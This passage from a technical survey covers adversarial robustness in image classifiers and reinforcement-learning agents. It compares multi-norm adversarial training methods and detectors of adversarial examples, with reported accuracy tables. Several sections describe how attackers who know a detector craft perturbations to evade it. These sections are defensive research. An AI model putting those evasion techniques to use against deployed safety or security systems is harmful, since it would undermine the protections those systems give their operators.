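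minimise over θ the expected value of [ max over i of ( max over δ in Sᵢ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ) ]

Average training uses all n versions:

minimise over θ the expected value of [ (1/n) · sum over i of ( max over δ in Sᵢ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ) ]

With three perturbation types and ten-step attacks, worst-case training takes 31 gradient computations per batch, compared with 11 for a single type. Average training takes 33, because the weight update uses three versions of each image. ℓ1 attacks often need more steps because the steepest ℓ1 step changes only one pixel value. Tramèr and Boneh designed an attack that changes many of the values with the largest gradients at once, but they still gave it 20 steps on CIFAR-10.

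Maini, Wong and Kolter, in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, merge the attacks into one. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), computes one gradient per step and uses it to derive a candidate move for each norm: the signs of the gradient for ℓ∞, the gradient scaled to a fixed length for ℓ2, and its largest entries for ℓ1. It projects each candidate back into that norm's perturbation set, runs the network on all of them, and continues from the one with the highest loss. With three norms and ten steps, this takes 11 gradient computations and about 30 extra runs of the network without gradients. MSD can switch norms partway through an attack, which separate attacks cannot do.

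### Why resisting one type can cost resistance to another

Tramèr and Boneh proved that some conflict between robustness to different perturbation types is unavoidable in a simple setting that Tsipras and co-workers had used to study clean and robust accuracy. In that setting, one strong input equals the label 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak inputs are mostly noise.

In that setting, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can make the weak inputs point to the wrong label but can hardly move the strong one. Tramèr and Boneh added an attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 2, which is just enough to turn the strong input from +1 to −1. Shifting all the weak inputs by 0.06 would take an ℓ1 budget of 600.

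The proof compares two attacked examples. In an example labelled +1, the ℓ∞ attacker reverses the weak inputs, so the strong input indicates +1 and the weak ones indicate −1. In an example labelled −1, the ℓ1 attacker reverses the strong input, which gives the same pattern. The two attacked examples have the same distribution of inputs, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same holds when the labels are swapped. A classifier's accuracies under these two attacks therefore add up to 100%, and its accuracies under the strongest attacks of each type add up to at most 100%. A classifier with 95% accuracy against the ℓ∞ attacker has at most 5% against the ℓ1 attacker, and no classifier has a higher average accuracy across the two than one that always gives the same label.

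A second theorem considers ℓ∞ changes alongside small rotations and shifts, which can move the strong input and so hide it among the weak ones. If the strong input can land in any of 49 positions, as with shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, a separate classifier for each type of perturbation can keep its error below 10%, but a single classifier's average error across both types is at least about 42.5%.

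These results depend on the budgets. If the ℓ1 budget were just under 1, the attacker could not change the sign of the strong input, and a classifier using only that input would have 95% accuracy against both attackers. Tramèr and Boneh also acknowledge that real data are far more complex. The theorem makes a conflict plausible for real pictures, but measuring it requires experiments.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

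Tramèr and Boneh trained MNIST networks with perturbation budgets of 0.3 for ℓ∞, 10 for ℓ1 and 2 for ℓ2. The table gives accuracy in percent, where an image counts as an error if any of several attacks makes the network misclassify it.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 99.1 | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| ℓ1 only | 98.9 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| ℓ2 only | 98.5 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 |
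| Average of three | 97.3 | 76.7 | 53.9 | 58.3 | 49.9 |
| Worst of three | 97.2 | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 |

If the perturbation types did not conflict, one network could match the best specialist on each type, and its union accuracy could reach 71.8%. The network trained on the worst of three perturbations for each example scores 19 points lower.

Testing with gradient attacks alone would have missed most of this gap. The full version of *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* reports accuracy by attack. The worst-of-three network kept 75.7% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD and 71.8% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, but 59.7% under the boundary attack, which uses only the network's predicted labels. The network trained on ℓ∞ alone fell from 78.1% under ℓ2 PGD to 14.0% under the boundary attack.

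MNIST networks learn brightness thresholds that mask gradients. A typical threshold unit outputs zero until a pixel exceeds 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, so an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.3 cannot activate these units. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack can raise a few pixels above 0.3, but the gradient through the unit is zero below that threshold, so PGD has no gradient to follow in choosing which pixels to brighten. The masking arose even though the training attacks took 40 to 100 steps.

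On CIFAR-10, the budgets were 4/255 for ℓ∞ and about 7.8 for ℓ1. The rotation attack could also shift the image by up to three pixels. The next table gives union accuracy for pairs of types. Its last column gives the accuracy a network could reach if the two types did not conflict.

| Dataset and types | ℓ∞ training only | Other type only | Average | Worst case | No conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
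| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 16.4 | 53.1 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 66.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotations | 8.7 | 0.0 | 65.2 | 65.7 | 71.0 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and rotations | 0.2 | 0.0 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 91.4 |

The conflict lowers accuracy by about five to eight points here, far less than in the theorem. The CIFAR-10 networks trained on two types reached 100% accuracy on their training data, so at least part of the drop comes from poor generalisation, which more data might reduce.

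### Attacks that mix types

Union accuracy is measured against an attacker who uses one perturbation type per picture. Tramèr and Boneh also tested an attacker who uses a share β of one budget and 1 − β of the other on the same picture. Mixing two norms gives the attacker no advantage against a linear classifier, because if the full budgets can shift the score by v₁ and v₂, the mixture can shift it by at most βv₁ + (1 − β)v₂, which never exceeds the larger of v₁ and v₂.

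On CIFAR-10, mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%, roughly as expected from the linear argument. Mixing ℓ∞ changes with rotations lowered accuracy more, from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. A network that resists each type separately can therefore still fail against a combination of the two at half strength.

### A worked example: good separate scores, poor union accuracy

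The following counts are invented. Two models face three attacks on the same 100 pictures.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures that resist all three attacks | 30 | 60 |
| Pictures that fail only under ℓ∞ changes | 20 | 0 |
| Pictures that fail only under warps | 20 | 0 |
| Pictures that fail only under recolouring | 20 | 0 |
| Pictures that fail under all three | 10 | 40 |
| Accuracy under each attack | 70% | 60% |
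| Union accuracy | 30% | 60% |

Model A is ten points more accurate than model B under every attack and on average, but an attacker who can choose the type fools model A on 70 pictures and model B on only 40. Union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest single accuracy, as *S2O* (2026) notes, but it can be much lower. If a model is 70% accurate under each of three attacks, its union accuracy can be anywhere from 10% to 70%, depending on how much the errors overlap.

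In practice, errors overlap heavily across the three norms but not across more varied attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) tested CIFAR-10 networks on eight unseen attacks, including patches, fog and elastic warps. Their multi-norm network averaged 40.4% accuracy across the attacks, but its union accuracy, the share of images it classified correctly under every attack, was 15.9%. A network trained on ℓ∞ alone averaged 30.5%, with a union accuracy of 2.0%.

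### Training on the two extreme norms

Croce and Hein found that training can often leave out ℓ2. Suppose a linear classifier has a margin m, meaning that the score must shift by m to change the label. It resists the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 budgets if m is at least ε∞‖w‖₁ and at least ε₁ · max|wᵢ|. Multiplying the two conditions, and using the fact that ‖w‖₂² is never more than ‖w‖₁ · max|wᵢ|, gives

m ≥ √(ε₁ε∞) · ‖w‖₂

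so the classifier also resists every ℓ2 change of length up to √(ε₁ε∞). For the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 12 and 8/255, that is about 0.61, more than the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Deep networks are not linear, but in Croce and Hein's tests, changing the two budgets while keeping their product fixed left ℓ2 robustness much the same.

Their method, E-AT, therefore attacks each batch with either ℓ1 or ℓ∞ changes. During fine-tuning, it more often chooses the norm on which the network currently makes more errors. The table compares E-AT with other methods, all used to train the same small CIFAR-10 network from scratch. Stochastic training picks one of the three norms at random for each batch.

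| Training | Clean (%) | ℓ∞ (%) | ℓ2 (%) | ℓ1 (%) | Union (%) | Relative time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 1.0 |
| Stochastic | 83.9 | 40.7 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 40.4 | 1.1 |
| Average | 84.6 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 40.1 | 3.2 |
| Worst case | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 | 3.1 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 | 2.0 |
| E-AT | 81.9 | 43.0 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 | 1.1 |

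Stochastic training does as well as average training in a third of the time. MSD and worst-case training perform equally well in this comparison, although Maini and colleagues reported union accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 47.0% for MSD and 34.9% for worst-case training. Their worst-case runs probably settled on a poor compromise between the norms. On MNIST, worst-case training passed 40% union accuracy with only a tenth of the settings they tried, while MSD passed 50% with about 40% of them. MSD is thus easier to tune and faster to train than worst-case training, but its higher peak accuracy is less certain.

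### Fine-tuning a robust model

Fine-tuning a network that already resists one norm saves far more training time. Croce and Hein used E-AT to fine-tune a large CIFAR-10 network for three epochs, starting from 65.6% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 8.1% under ℓ1 attacks. Union accuracy rose from 8.1% to 51.2%, while ℓ∞ accuracy fell by 11.3 points. On ImageNet, one epoch raised a small transformer's union accuracy from 2.7% to 26.7% and lowered its clean accuracy from 72.8% to 68.0%. Fine-tuning an ordinary model this briefly did not give competitive robustness.

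In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) try to preserve more of the original robustness. Their method attacks each picture in two norms, usually ℓ∞ and ℓ1, and trains on the version with the higher loss. For pictures that the network still classifies correctly under the ℓ∞ attack, it also penalises differences between the network's outputs under the two attacks. When training from scratch, it adds, layer by layer, the parts of an ordinary training update that point in a similar direction to the adversarial update.

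RAMP raised the large CIFAR-10 network's union accuracy to 53.3%, compared with 51.6% for E-AT in the same tests. On the ImageNet transformer, it reached 29.1%, compared with 23.4% for E-AT, but clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower. Each epoch takes about twice as long as with E-AT. When networks were trained from scratch, RAMP's best union accuracy was 44.6%, too close to the 44.0% from worst-case training to say confidently which method is better.

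The extra computation is easier to justify when the ℓ2 budget is large. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, well above the 0.61 that the linear argument covers, E-AT's union accuracy was 25.5%, compared with 35.6% for worst-case training and 37.1% for RAMP.

### Averaging specialists

In *Generalist++*, Wang and colleagues train a separate copy of the network for each task, for example one on ℓ∞ changes and one on ℓ2 changes, and keep a running average of their weights:

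θ_avg ← 0.999 · θ_avg + 0.001 · (γθ₁ + (1 − γ)θ₂)

After 75 epochs, the method starts copying the average back to both specialists at intervals to keep them from drifting too far apart. The final model is no larger than an ordinary one, but training it requires running both specialists.

A ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 reached 46.2% accuracy under ℓ∞ AutoAttack and 65.1% under ℓ2 AutoAttack. The paper reports its "union" robustness as 55.7%, which is the average of the two. True union accuracy counts only the images classified correctly under both attacks, so it can be at most 46.2%. The RAMP network in the same table scored 48.3% and 55.6%, so it could be better against an attacker who chooses the norm. On a larger network, Generalist++ beat RAMP on both norms, with 53.3% against 50.0% under ℓ∞ and 68.1% against 58.9% under ℓ2.

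Some of this gain may come from weight averaging, which also helps ordinary PGD training. The comparison may also understate how well the competing methods perform, since E-AT scored 35.0% under ℓ∞ attacks in it, eight points less than Croce and Hein had reported for a similar network. On ImageNet, the gains over ordinary adversarial training were below two points for each norm.

Union accuracy remains low on harder datasets. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which routes each image among several specialised components, reports 18.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.2% for MSD.

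### Training within a perceptual distance

Adding norms one by one cannot cover every change that a person would overlook. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, instead define one broad perturbation set using LPIPS, the network-based measure of visual difference. If φ(x) stands for the network's rescaled internal activations on picture x, the distance is

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

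An attack on this set cannot simply clip pixel values, because the limit itself depends on a network. One of Laidlaw and colleagues' attacks turns the limit into a penalty and maximises

L(x′, y) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

The penalty is zero as long as the altered picture stays within the budget, and the attack adjusts λ until it finds a picture within the budget that the model misclassifies. Perceptual adversarial training uses a faster version of this attack.

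On 100 ImageNet classes, the resulting network had 32.5% union accuracy against ℓ∞, ℓ2, JPEG, spatial and recolouring attacks, although it had trained on none of them. Networks trained on ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes reached 12.3% and 0.5%, respectively. In a separate test, LPIPS also agreed well with people's judgments of how noticeable seven kinds of perturbation were.

The advantage depends on which attacks are tested. On Croce and Hein's eight attacks, a perceptually trained CIFAR-10 network had 8.0% union accuracy, compared with 15.9% for E-AT, though the two networks had different designs. The perceptual network was much better against fog but much worse against JPEG changes and changes to a few pixels. Conspicuous changes such as patches can fall outside the perceptual set. Against patches, both networks scored about 38%, compared with 21.6% for ℓ∞ training and 8.1% for ordinary training.

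### Attacks that appear after deployment

A defender may learn of a new attack only after deploying a model, but fine-tuning on that attack alone weakens the old defences. When Croce and Hein fine-tuned their large ℓ∞-trained network on ℓ1 perturbations alone, its accuracy under ℓ1 attack rose from 8.1% to 70.2%, but its accuracy under ℓ∞ attack fell from 65.6% to 33.9%. Alternating between the two norms gave 58.3% for ℓ1 and 54.3% for ℓ∞.

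In 2025, Dai and co-workers studied this problem under the name continual robust training, in which a defender updates a model each time a new attack appears. They showed that the gap between a model's losses under two attacks is limited by how far each attack moves the logits from their values on the clean image. If neither attack moves them far, both losses stay close to the clean loss and therefore to each other. They added a penalty on this movement to the initial training and to each update. The penalty improved robustness across many combinations of old and new attacks and added little training time. The defender still has to know about an attack before training on it, so the model remains exposed until it is updated.

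### When wider training is worth its cost

For the small CIFAR-10 network, replacing ℓ∞ training with worst-case training over three norms lowers ℓ∞ accuracy by 2.4 points and raises union accuracy by 37.7. If some attackers use only ℓ∞ changes and the rest choose the worst norm, the wider training prevents more errors on attacked pictures once the second group accounts for more than

2.4 / (2.4 + 37.7) ≈ 6%

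of attacks. For the large network that Croce and Hein fine-tuned, the threshold is 21%, because it gave up more ℓ∞ accuracy. Neither figure includes lost clean accuracy, which was 3.6 points for the small network and matters more when attacks are rare.

Training against several perturbation types is therefore a good choice when an attacker can plausibly switch types, but not when the application restricts attackers to one. Running a few epochs of E-AT on an existing robust model is the way to start that takes the least computation. Worst-case training or RAMP makes more sense when the ℓ2 budget exceeds √(ε₁ε∞) or when an extra point or two of union accuracy justifies two to three times the computation. If rotations or warps are realistic threats, the training attack needs to include them too, and the final test should include mixed and gradient-free attacks.

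## Why single-step perturbations are easier to detect than optimised ones

Even a model trained against several perturbation types misclassifies some attacked inputs, and a detector can catch some of these errors. The best CIFAR-10 networks misclassify about 26% of attacked pictures. If a detector flagged half of those errors, 13% of attacked pictures would be both wrong and unflagged, and the system could pass the flagged ones to a person or a fallback program. An attacker who knew about the detector would try to fool both it and the model, so the 13% could be higher in practice.

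A detector's true positive rate is the share of perturbed inputs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs it flags. A stricter threshold lowers both, so neither means much without the other. Ordinary inputs usually far outnumber attacked ones, so even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are perturbed. A detector with a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1% raises 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, recommend reporting at least the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate.

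### A curvature test for game-playing agents

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen designed a detector for reinforcement learning agents that play Atari video games. It measures how far the loss near an observation departs from a straight-line forecast. Let a* be the action that the agent prefers on receiving observation s, and let the loss be

J(s) = −log π(a*|s)

where π(a*|s) is the probability that the policy gives to a*. The detector takes a small step η from s, keeps a* fixed, and computes

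𝓛(s) = J(s + η) − [ J(s) + ∇J(s) · η ]

η = ε · sign(∇J(s)) / ‖∇J(s)‖₂

The bracketed term is the first-order approximation, the value the loss would have at the new point if it were linear. If the loss is 0.10 at s, the linear term adds 0.06, and the actual loss after the step is 0.12, then 𝓛 = 0.12 − 0.16 = −0.04. For a smooth loss, 𝓛 is roughly ½ηᵀHη, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, so 𝓛 measures curvature along η. Here ε is the size of the detector's step and is unrelated to the attacker's budget.

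To calibrate the detector, Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen let the agent play without interference and record the mean and standard deviation of 𝓛. The detector then flags any observation whose 𝓛 lies more than t standard deviations from that mean, with t set to give the desired false positive rate. Calibration requires no examples of attacks. Checking an observation takes one gradient computation and two runs of the policy, which is little enough computation to do during play.

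### What the curvature proposition proves

𝓛 was mostly negative and varied little on ordinary observations, but it was clearly higher on perturbed ones. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen attribute this difference to how attacks work. An attack adjusts the observation itself, whereas training adjusts the network's weights using all the observations the agent meets, so nothing in particular makes training flatten the loss around any one of them.

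Suppose the attacker wants the agent to take action τ and looks for an observation s′ that minimises

f(s′) = J(s′, τ) + D(s′)

where J(s′, τ) is the loss with τ as the desired action and D is a convex penalty on the distance from the original observation. The proposition states that if the attack ends at a local minimum of f, and the curvature of D is at most c in every direction, then the curvature of J there is at least −c in every direction. The proof is short. At a local minimum, f cannot curve downwards in any direction. Its curvature is the curvature of J plus that of D, so J can curve downwards by no more than c.

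For example, let c = 2 in one dimension. Where J has a curvature of −5, f has a curvature of at most −3, so the attacker can still lower f by moving. The attack can therefore finish only where the curvature of J is −2 or higher. If the attack has succeeded, τ is the agent's preferred action, so this bound also limits how negative 𝓛 can be.

The proposition does not cover ordinary observations, whose more negative curvature is an experimental finding. It also assumes that the attack reaches a local minimum of f, which Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen acknowledge is not true in practice. The Carlini-Wagner attack comes closest to meeting this assumption because it minimises a weighted sum of a loss and a squared distance, although that loss is not the cross-entropy used in the test. FGSM takes only one step, whether or not it ends near a minimum. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen argue that attacks with a fixed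 budget implicitly solve a similar problem, but the resemblance is loose for a single-step attack.

### Detection rates in seven games

The experiments compared the curvature test with two others. A simpler first-order test measures how much the loss changes when the detector adds random noise. The odds-based test, from *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019), measures how noise shifts the scores of the other actions relative to the preferred one. The table gives the percentage of true positives at a 1% false positive rate, with averages over the seven games.

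| Attack | Curvature test, range | Curvature test, average | First-order test, average | Odds-based test, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.4–100 | 99.8 | 77.1 | 61.9 |
| Multi-step FGSM with momentum | 91.0–100 | 98.3 | 81.5 | 68.5 |
| Multi-step FGSM with Nesterov momentum | 86.5–100 | 96.4 | 80.5 | 71.2 |
| DeepFool | 86.0–99.6 | 92.9 | 77.0 | 43.5 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 71.3–98.8 | 85.5 | 54.9 | 3.6 |
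| Elastic-net | 68.7–94.3 | 80.0 | 50.3 | 10.1 |

All three tests detect FGSM perturbations more often than Carlini-Wagner or elastic-net ones. The gap is widest for the odds-based test, which detected at most 11.8% of Carlini-Wagner perturbations in any game and only 0.4% in Seaquest.

The proposition does not explain why the curvature test flags FGSM more reliably than the Carlini-Wagner attack, because the proposition's assumption fits Carlini-Wagner better. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen measured this difference but did not derive it.

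### Overshooting the boundary

A likely explanation is that FGSM changes the input more than is necessary to cause a misclassification. It changes every input value by the maximum allowed amount, so the result is often well beyond the decision boundary, while the Carlini-Wagner attack usually stops just past it.

In the earlier example of a linear classifier with 3,072 equal weights, a change of ℓ2 length 0.90 is enough to bring a score of 0.5 down to the boundary. FGSM at 8/255 makes a change of length 1.74, so it crosses the boundary about halfway and ends on the wrong side with a score of −0.46.

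Roth and colleagues measured something similar on a CIFAR-10 network, using PGD at 8/255. On average, the label changed 43% of the way along the line from the original picture to the altered one. The altered pictures were also farther from the nearest boundary than the originals, at an average ℓ2 distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27.

For a given attack, larger perturbations are also easier to detect. Roth and colleagues varied the budget and, separately, the share of altered pixel values they kept, which they chose at random. Their detection rate rose with both. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) found that a larger ε generally fooled the classifier more often but made the perturbation easier to detect.

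If this explanation is right, detection depends mainly on how much of the budget the attack uses, and less on the number of steps. The results for the two momentum attacks support this. These attacks take many steps within a fixed budget, yet the curvature test flags them almost as often as it flags FGSM, and the other two tests flag them slightly more often.

DeepFool also stops just past the boundary, yet the curvature test flagged it more often than the Carlini-Wagner attack in all seven games, so overshooting is probably only part of the reason. A direct check would be to shrink FGSM's budget and raise the confidence required of the Carlini-Wagner attack until their perturbations had the same length, then compare the detection rates.

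### Detectors that reverse the order

Some detectors work better on small perturbations. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) simplifies an image, for example by replacing each pixel value with the median of its neighbours, and compares the network's outputs before and after. A large difference suggests an attack. On CIFAR-10, median smoothing restored the right label for 87% of one set of Carlini-Wagner examples but only 38% of FGSM examples. The FGSM perturbations were three times as large (average ℓ2 norm 0.863 against 0.288), so more of their effect survived the smoothing. Roth and colleagues report that feature squeezing detected 100% of Carlini-Wagner examples and 55% of PGD examples, with under 5% false positives.

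The odds-based test also did much better on images than on Atari games. It relies on the original class still surrounding an adversarial example in most directions, so that noise tends to push the scores back towards that class. On CIFAR-10 it flagged 95.0% of PGD examples with 0.8% false positives, and 91.6% of Carlini-Wagner examples with 4.8% false positives. The higher false positive rate for Carlini-Wagner explains some of the gap between 91.6% and the 3.6% in Atari games, but probably not most of it. Detection rates therefore depend on the combination of attack, detector and task.

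Tramèr and colleagues identify two traces that standard attacks leave. PGD raises the loss as far as it can, so the model classifies its examples with abnormally high confidence. Carlini-Wagner examples lie abnormally close to the decision boundary, so noise easily changes their label. A detector can look for either trace, but an adversarial example need not have either one.

### Detectors trained on attacked pictures

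Metzen and colleagues trained a small second network to detect attacks from the classifier's internal activations, using equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures, so guessing would be 50% accurate. On ten ImageNet classes, a detector trained on FGSM was 89% accurate on FGSM examples, 66% on a multi-step ℓ2 attack and 61% on ℓ2 DeepFool. A detector trained on ℓ2 DeepFool was between 81% and 88% accurate on all five attacks tested, so training on the harder attack generalised much better.

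The same asymmetry holds for perturbation size. Detectors trained with a small ε recognised larger perturbations, but those trained with a large ε often missed smaller ones, a weakness an attacker can exploit by making smaller perturbations. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes the same weakness in a similar detector.

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, including this one. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even when the attacker did not know a detector was present. All ten failed when the attacker knew the detector. The table shows three of the ten. The FGSM column gives results for FGSM and another simple attack that alters few pixels.

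| Detector | Data | Flagged, FGSM | Flagged, Carlini-Wagner | Flagged, attacker knows the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second network on activations (Metzen and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 99% | 81%, with 28% false positives | none |
| Extra class for attacked pictures | MNIST | nearly 100% | 98.5% | none |
| Disagreement when random units are switched off | MNIST | 96% | 75% | 2% |

Dropout, which switches off random units, was the only one of the ten detection methods that Carlini and Wagner considered not completely broken. On CIFAR-10, the attacker needed perturbations about five times as large to evade it, though still too small to see.

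Another detector depended on a quirk of MNIST. The border pixels of a handwritten digit are almost always exactly zero, and standard attacks change them slightly. The detector was effectively detecting these changes, and it found no difference on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner therefore advise against testing a detector on MNIST alone.

### When the attacker knows the detector

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested their detector against attackers who knew how it worked. They added 𝓛 to the Carlini-Wagner objective to search for small, effective perturbations with an ordinary-looking 𝓛. They ran up to 30,000 steps and searched over the attack's settings. At a 1% false positive rate, the average true positive rate fell from 85.5% to 63%, ranging from 38.1% in Seaquest to 84.9% in RoadRunner.

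The search kept only settings that lost at most 10% of the attack's impact on the agent's performance. Perturbations that were harder to detect also tended to do less harm. This trade-off helps the defender, but an attacker who accepts a larger loss of impact might evade the test more often than in these results.

One flagged observation may be enough to expose an attack on an agent that spans many observations. If the attacker must alter ten observations in Seaquest and the flags are independent, the chance of at least one flag is over 99%, compared with 10% for ten ordinary observations. Successive video frames are similar, so the flags are unlikely to be independent and the real benefit is probably smaller. Some detectors use sequences directly, such as one described in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that models the statistics of an agent's actions over time.

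A detector's designers may not test it against a strong enough attack, as the odds-based test shows. Roth and colleagues reported that it still flagged between 71% and 81% of perturbations from an attacker who knew about it. Tramèr and colleagues then built perturbations with neither of the usual traces, and the detection rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tried a similar attack in six Atari games. The odds-based test detected about 1% of the perturbations, no better than flagging observations at random, while the curvature test still caught between 86% and 99%, so evading one detector does not necessarily mean evading another. Their modified Carlini-Wagner attack was more effective against the curvature test.

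Tramèr and colleagues left open how well the odds-based test would work on an adversarially trained classifier. Their attack gives an altered picture scores like those of an ordinary picture from another class, which is hard to do on such a network. Adversarial training might therefore strengthen the detector as well as the classifier, but testing this would require an adaptive attack designed for that combination.

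### Detecting is nearly as hard as classifying

Designers often assume that flagging an attacked picture is much easier than classifying it correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the difference is limited. Call a detector robust on a picture if it accepts and correctly labels the clean version, and either rejects or correctly labels every version within distance ε. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that is robust up to distance ε/2:

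1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts, use its label.
2. If it rejects, search within distance ε/2 of the input for a picture that it accepts, and use that picture's label.

If the attacker has moved the picture by at most ε/2, the search range always contains a picture the detector accepts, namely the clean one. Any other picture in range is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the clean one, so if the detector accepts it, its label is right. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

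The search is impractical for a deep network, so the result does not yield a usable classifier, but it can be used to check published claims. One CIFAR-10 detector was claimed to have 75% robust accuracy against ℓ2 changes of up to 2.9. This implies that a classifier could have 75% robust accuracy against changes of up to 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors that Tramèr examined implied classifiers far better than any that were known. Most of their designers had not tested them against adaptive attacks.

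The check assumes that unlimited computing time during classification would not by itself make classifiers much more robust. Tramèr considers this likely, because adversarial training seems to be limited more by data than by computation, but he has no proof. A detector can also pass the check and still be broken. The odds-based test passed because its claimed robust accuracy of 66% at 8/255 was below the best classifier's 79% at 4/255, but the adaptive attack had already defeated it.

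### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) applies adversarial training to the detector itself. The method keeps the classifier fixed and trains a copy of it, the verifier, to recover the right label from PGD examples designed to mislead both networks. In use, the system rejects an image if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's label.

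They then attacked the two networks together. At 1% false positives on CIFAR-10, the verifier flagged 21.5% of successful ℓ∞ attacks, whether they came from PGD or from attacks it had not trained on. It flagged only 1.4% of attacks similar to Carlini-Wagner with an ℓ2 limit of 3.0. At 5% false positives, it flagged 2.7% of those, so it was less likely to flag an image altered this way than an unaltered one. The verifier still did substantially better under ℓ∞ attack than detectors based on confidence or internal features.

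The result was different on STL-10, a set of larger photographs, where the verifier flagged 47.2% of the ℓ2 attacks and 29.0% of PGD attacks. The attacks' relative size limits may explain the difference. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 picture, well below the ℓ2 attacker's limit of 3.0. On a colour picture of 96 by 96 pixels, the usual STL-10 size, it can reach 5.2. The ℓ2 attacker's limit would then have been higher than the training attack's on CIFAR-10 but lower on STL-10.

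Other recent work reports higher figures under different tests. *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (2025) reports almost perfect accuracy across several attacks without training on any particular one. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) studies vision-language models, sets its detection threshold to give 2% false positives on clean images, and includes tests on attacks not used to build the detector. *GraphRectify* (2026) transfers detectors from one network to another and includes attacks that target the classifier and detector together. Results against such joint attacks are the most informative, given how earlier detectors failed. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no current defence satisfactorily combines practical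 robustness, scalability and provable guarantees.

### What a test on FGSM alone shows

A high detection rate on FGSM shows that a detector catches large perturbations made without any attempt to hide them. Its rate on other attacks can be lower or higher. The odds-based test's rate drops from 61.9% to 3.6% in the Atari games, while feature squeezing does better on Carlini-Wagner examples than on FGSM. An FGSM test can reveal a faulty implementation, but it is poor evidence of security because an attacker can use a different method.

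A more useful evaluation would report the true positive rate at 1% false positives for a multi-step attack that uses the full budget, an attack that minimises the change, and an attack designed to evade the detector. For agents, it should also report how much the undetected perturbations reduce the agent's reward, since an attacker may have to weaken a perturbation to hide it.

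## Training reinforcement learning agents on perturbed observations

Adversarial training can help reinforcement learning agents act well on perturbed observations, but the method used for image classifiers does not transfer directly. An agent that misreads an observation may take an action that leaves it in a worse position, so losses can build up over an episode (one full run of the task), whereas a classifier that misreads an image makes only one error. The agent also has no fixed labels to train on, because the best action depends on later rewards that it has to estimate. And because it collects its own training data by acting, an attack that keeps it away from every reward leaves it nothing to learn from.

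The first attempts at adversarial training for reinforcement learning agents had little success. In 2017, Huang and co-workers attacked Atari-playing agents with FGSM, and Kos and Song used estimates of future reward to guide the search for perturbations. Kos and Song also tried adversarial training on Pong, with weak FGSM attacks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) report in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* that a later attempt by Behzadan and Munir raised the Pong score under attack only from −21 to −5, on a scale from −21 to 21.

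### Why a Q-learning agent can stop learning

Many Atari agents are deep Q-networks (DQNs). The network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Training moves each estimate towards

r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. Part of this target is the network's own output. Fischer, Stalder and colleagues (2019), in *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn that adversarial training applied directly to such a network can stop it from learning the game at all. The likely reason is feedback: perturbed observations distort the estimates, the distorted estimates become the next targets, and the agent's poor choices fill the training data with bad play.

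One approach uses two networks. The Q-network trains as usual on clean observations. A second network, the student, plays the game and trains on PGD-perturbed observations to pick the action that the Q-network rates highest for the clean version. That action serves as a label, which turns the robust part of training back into classification.

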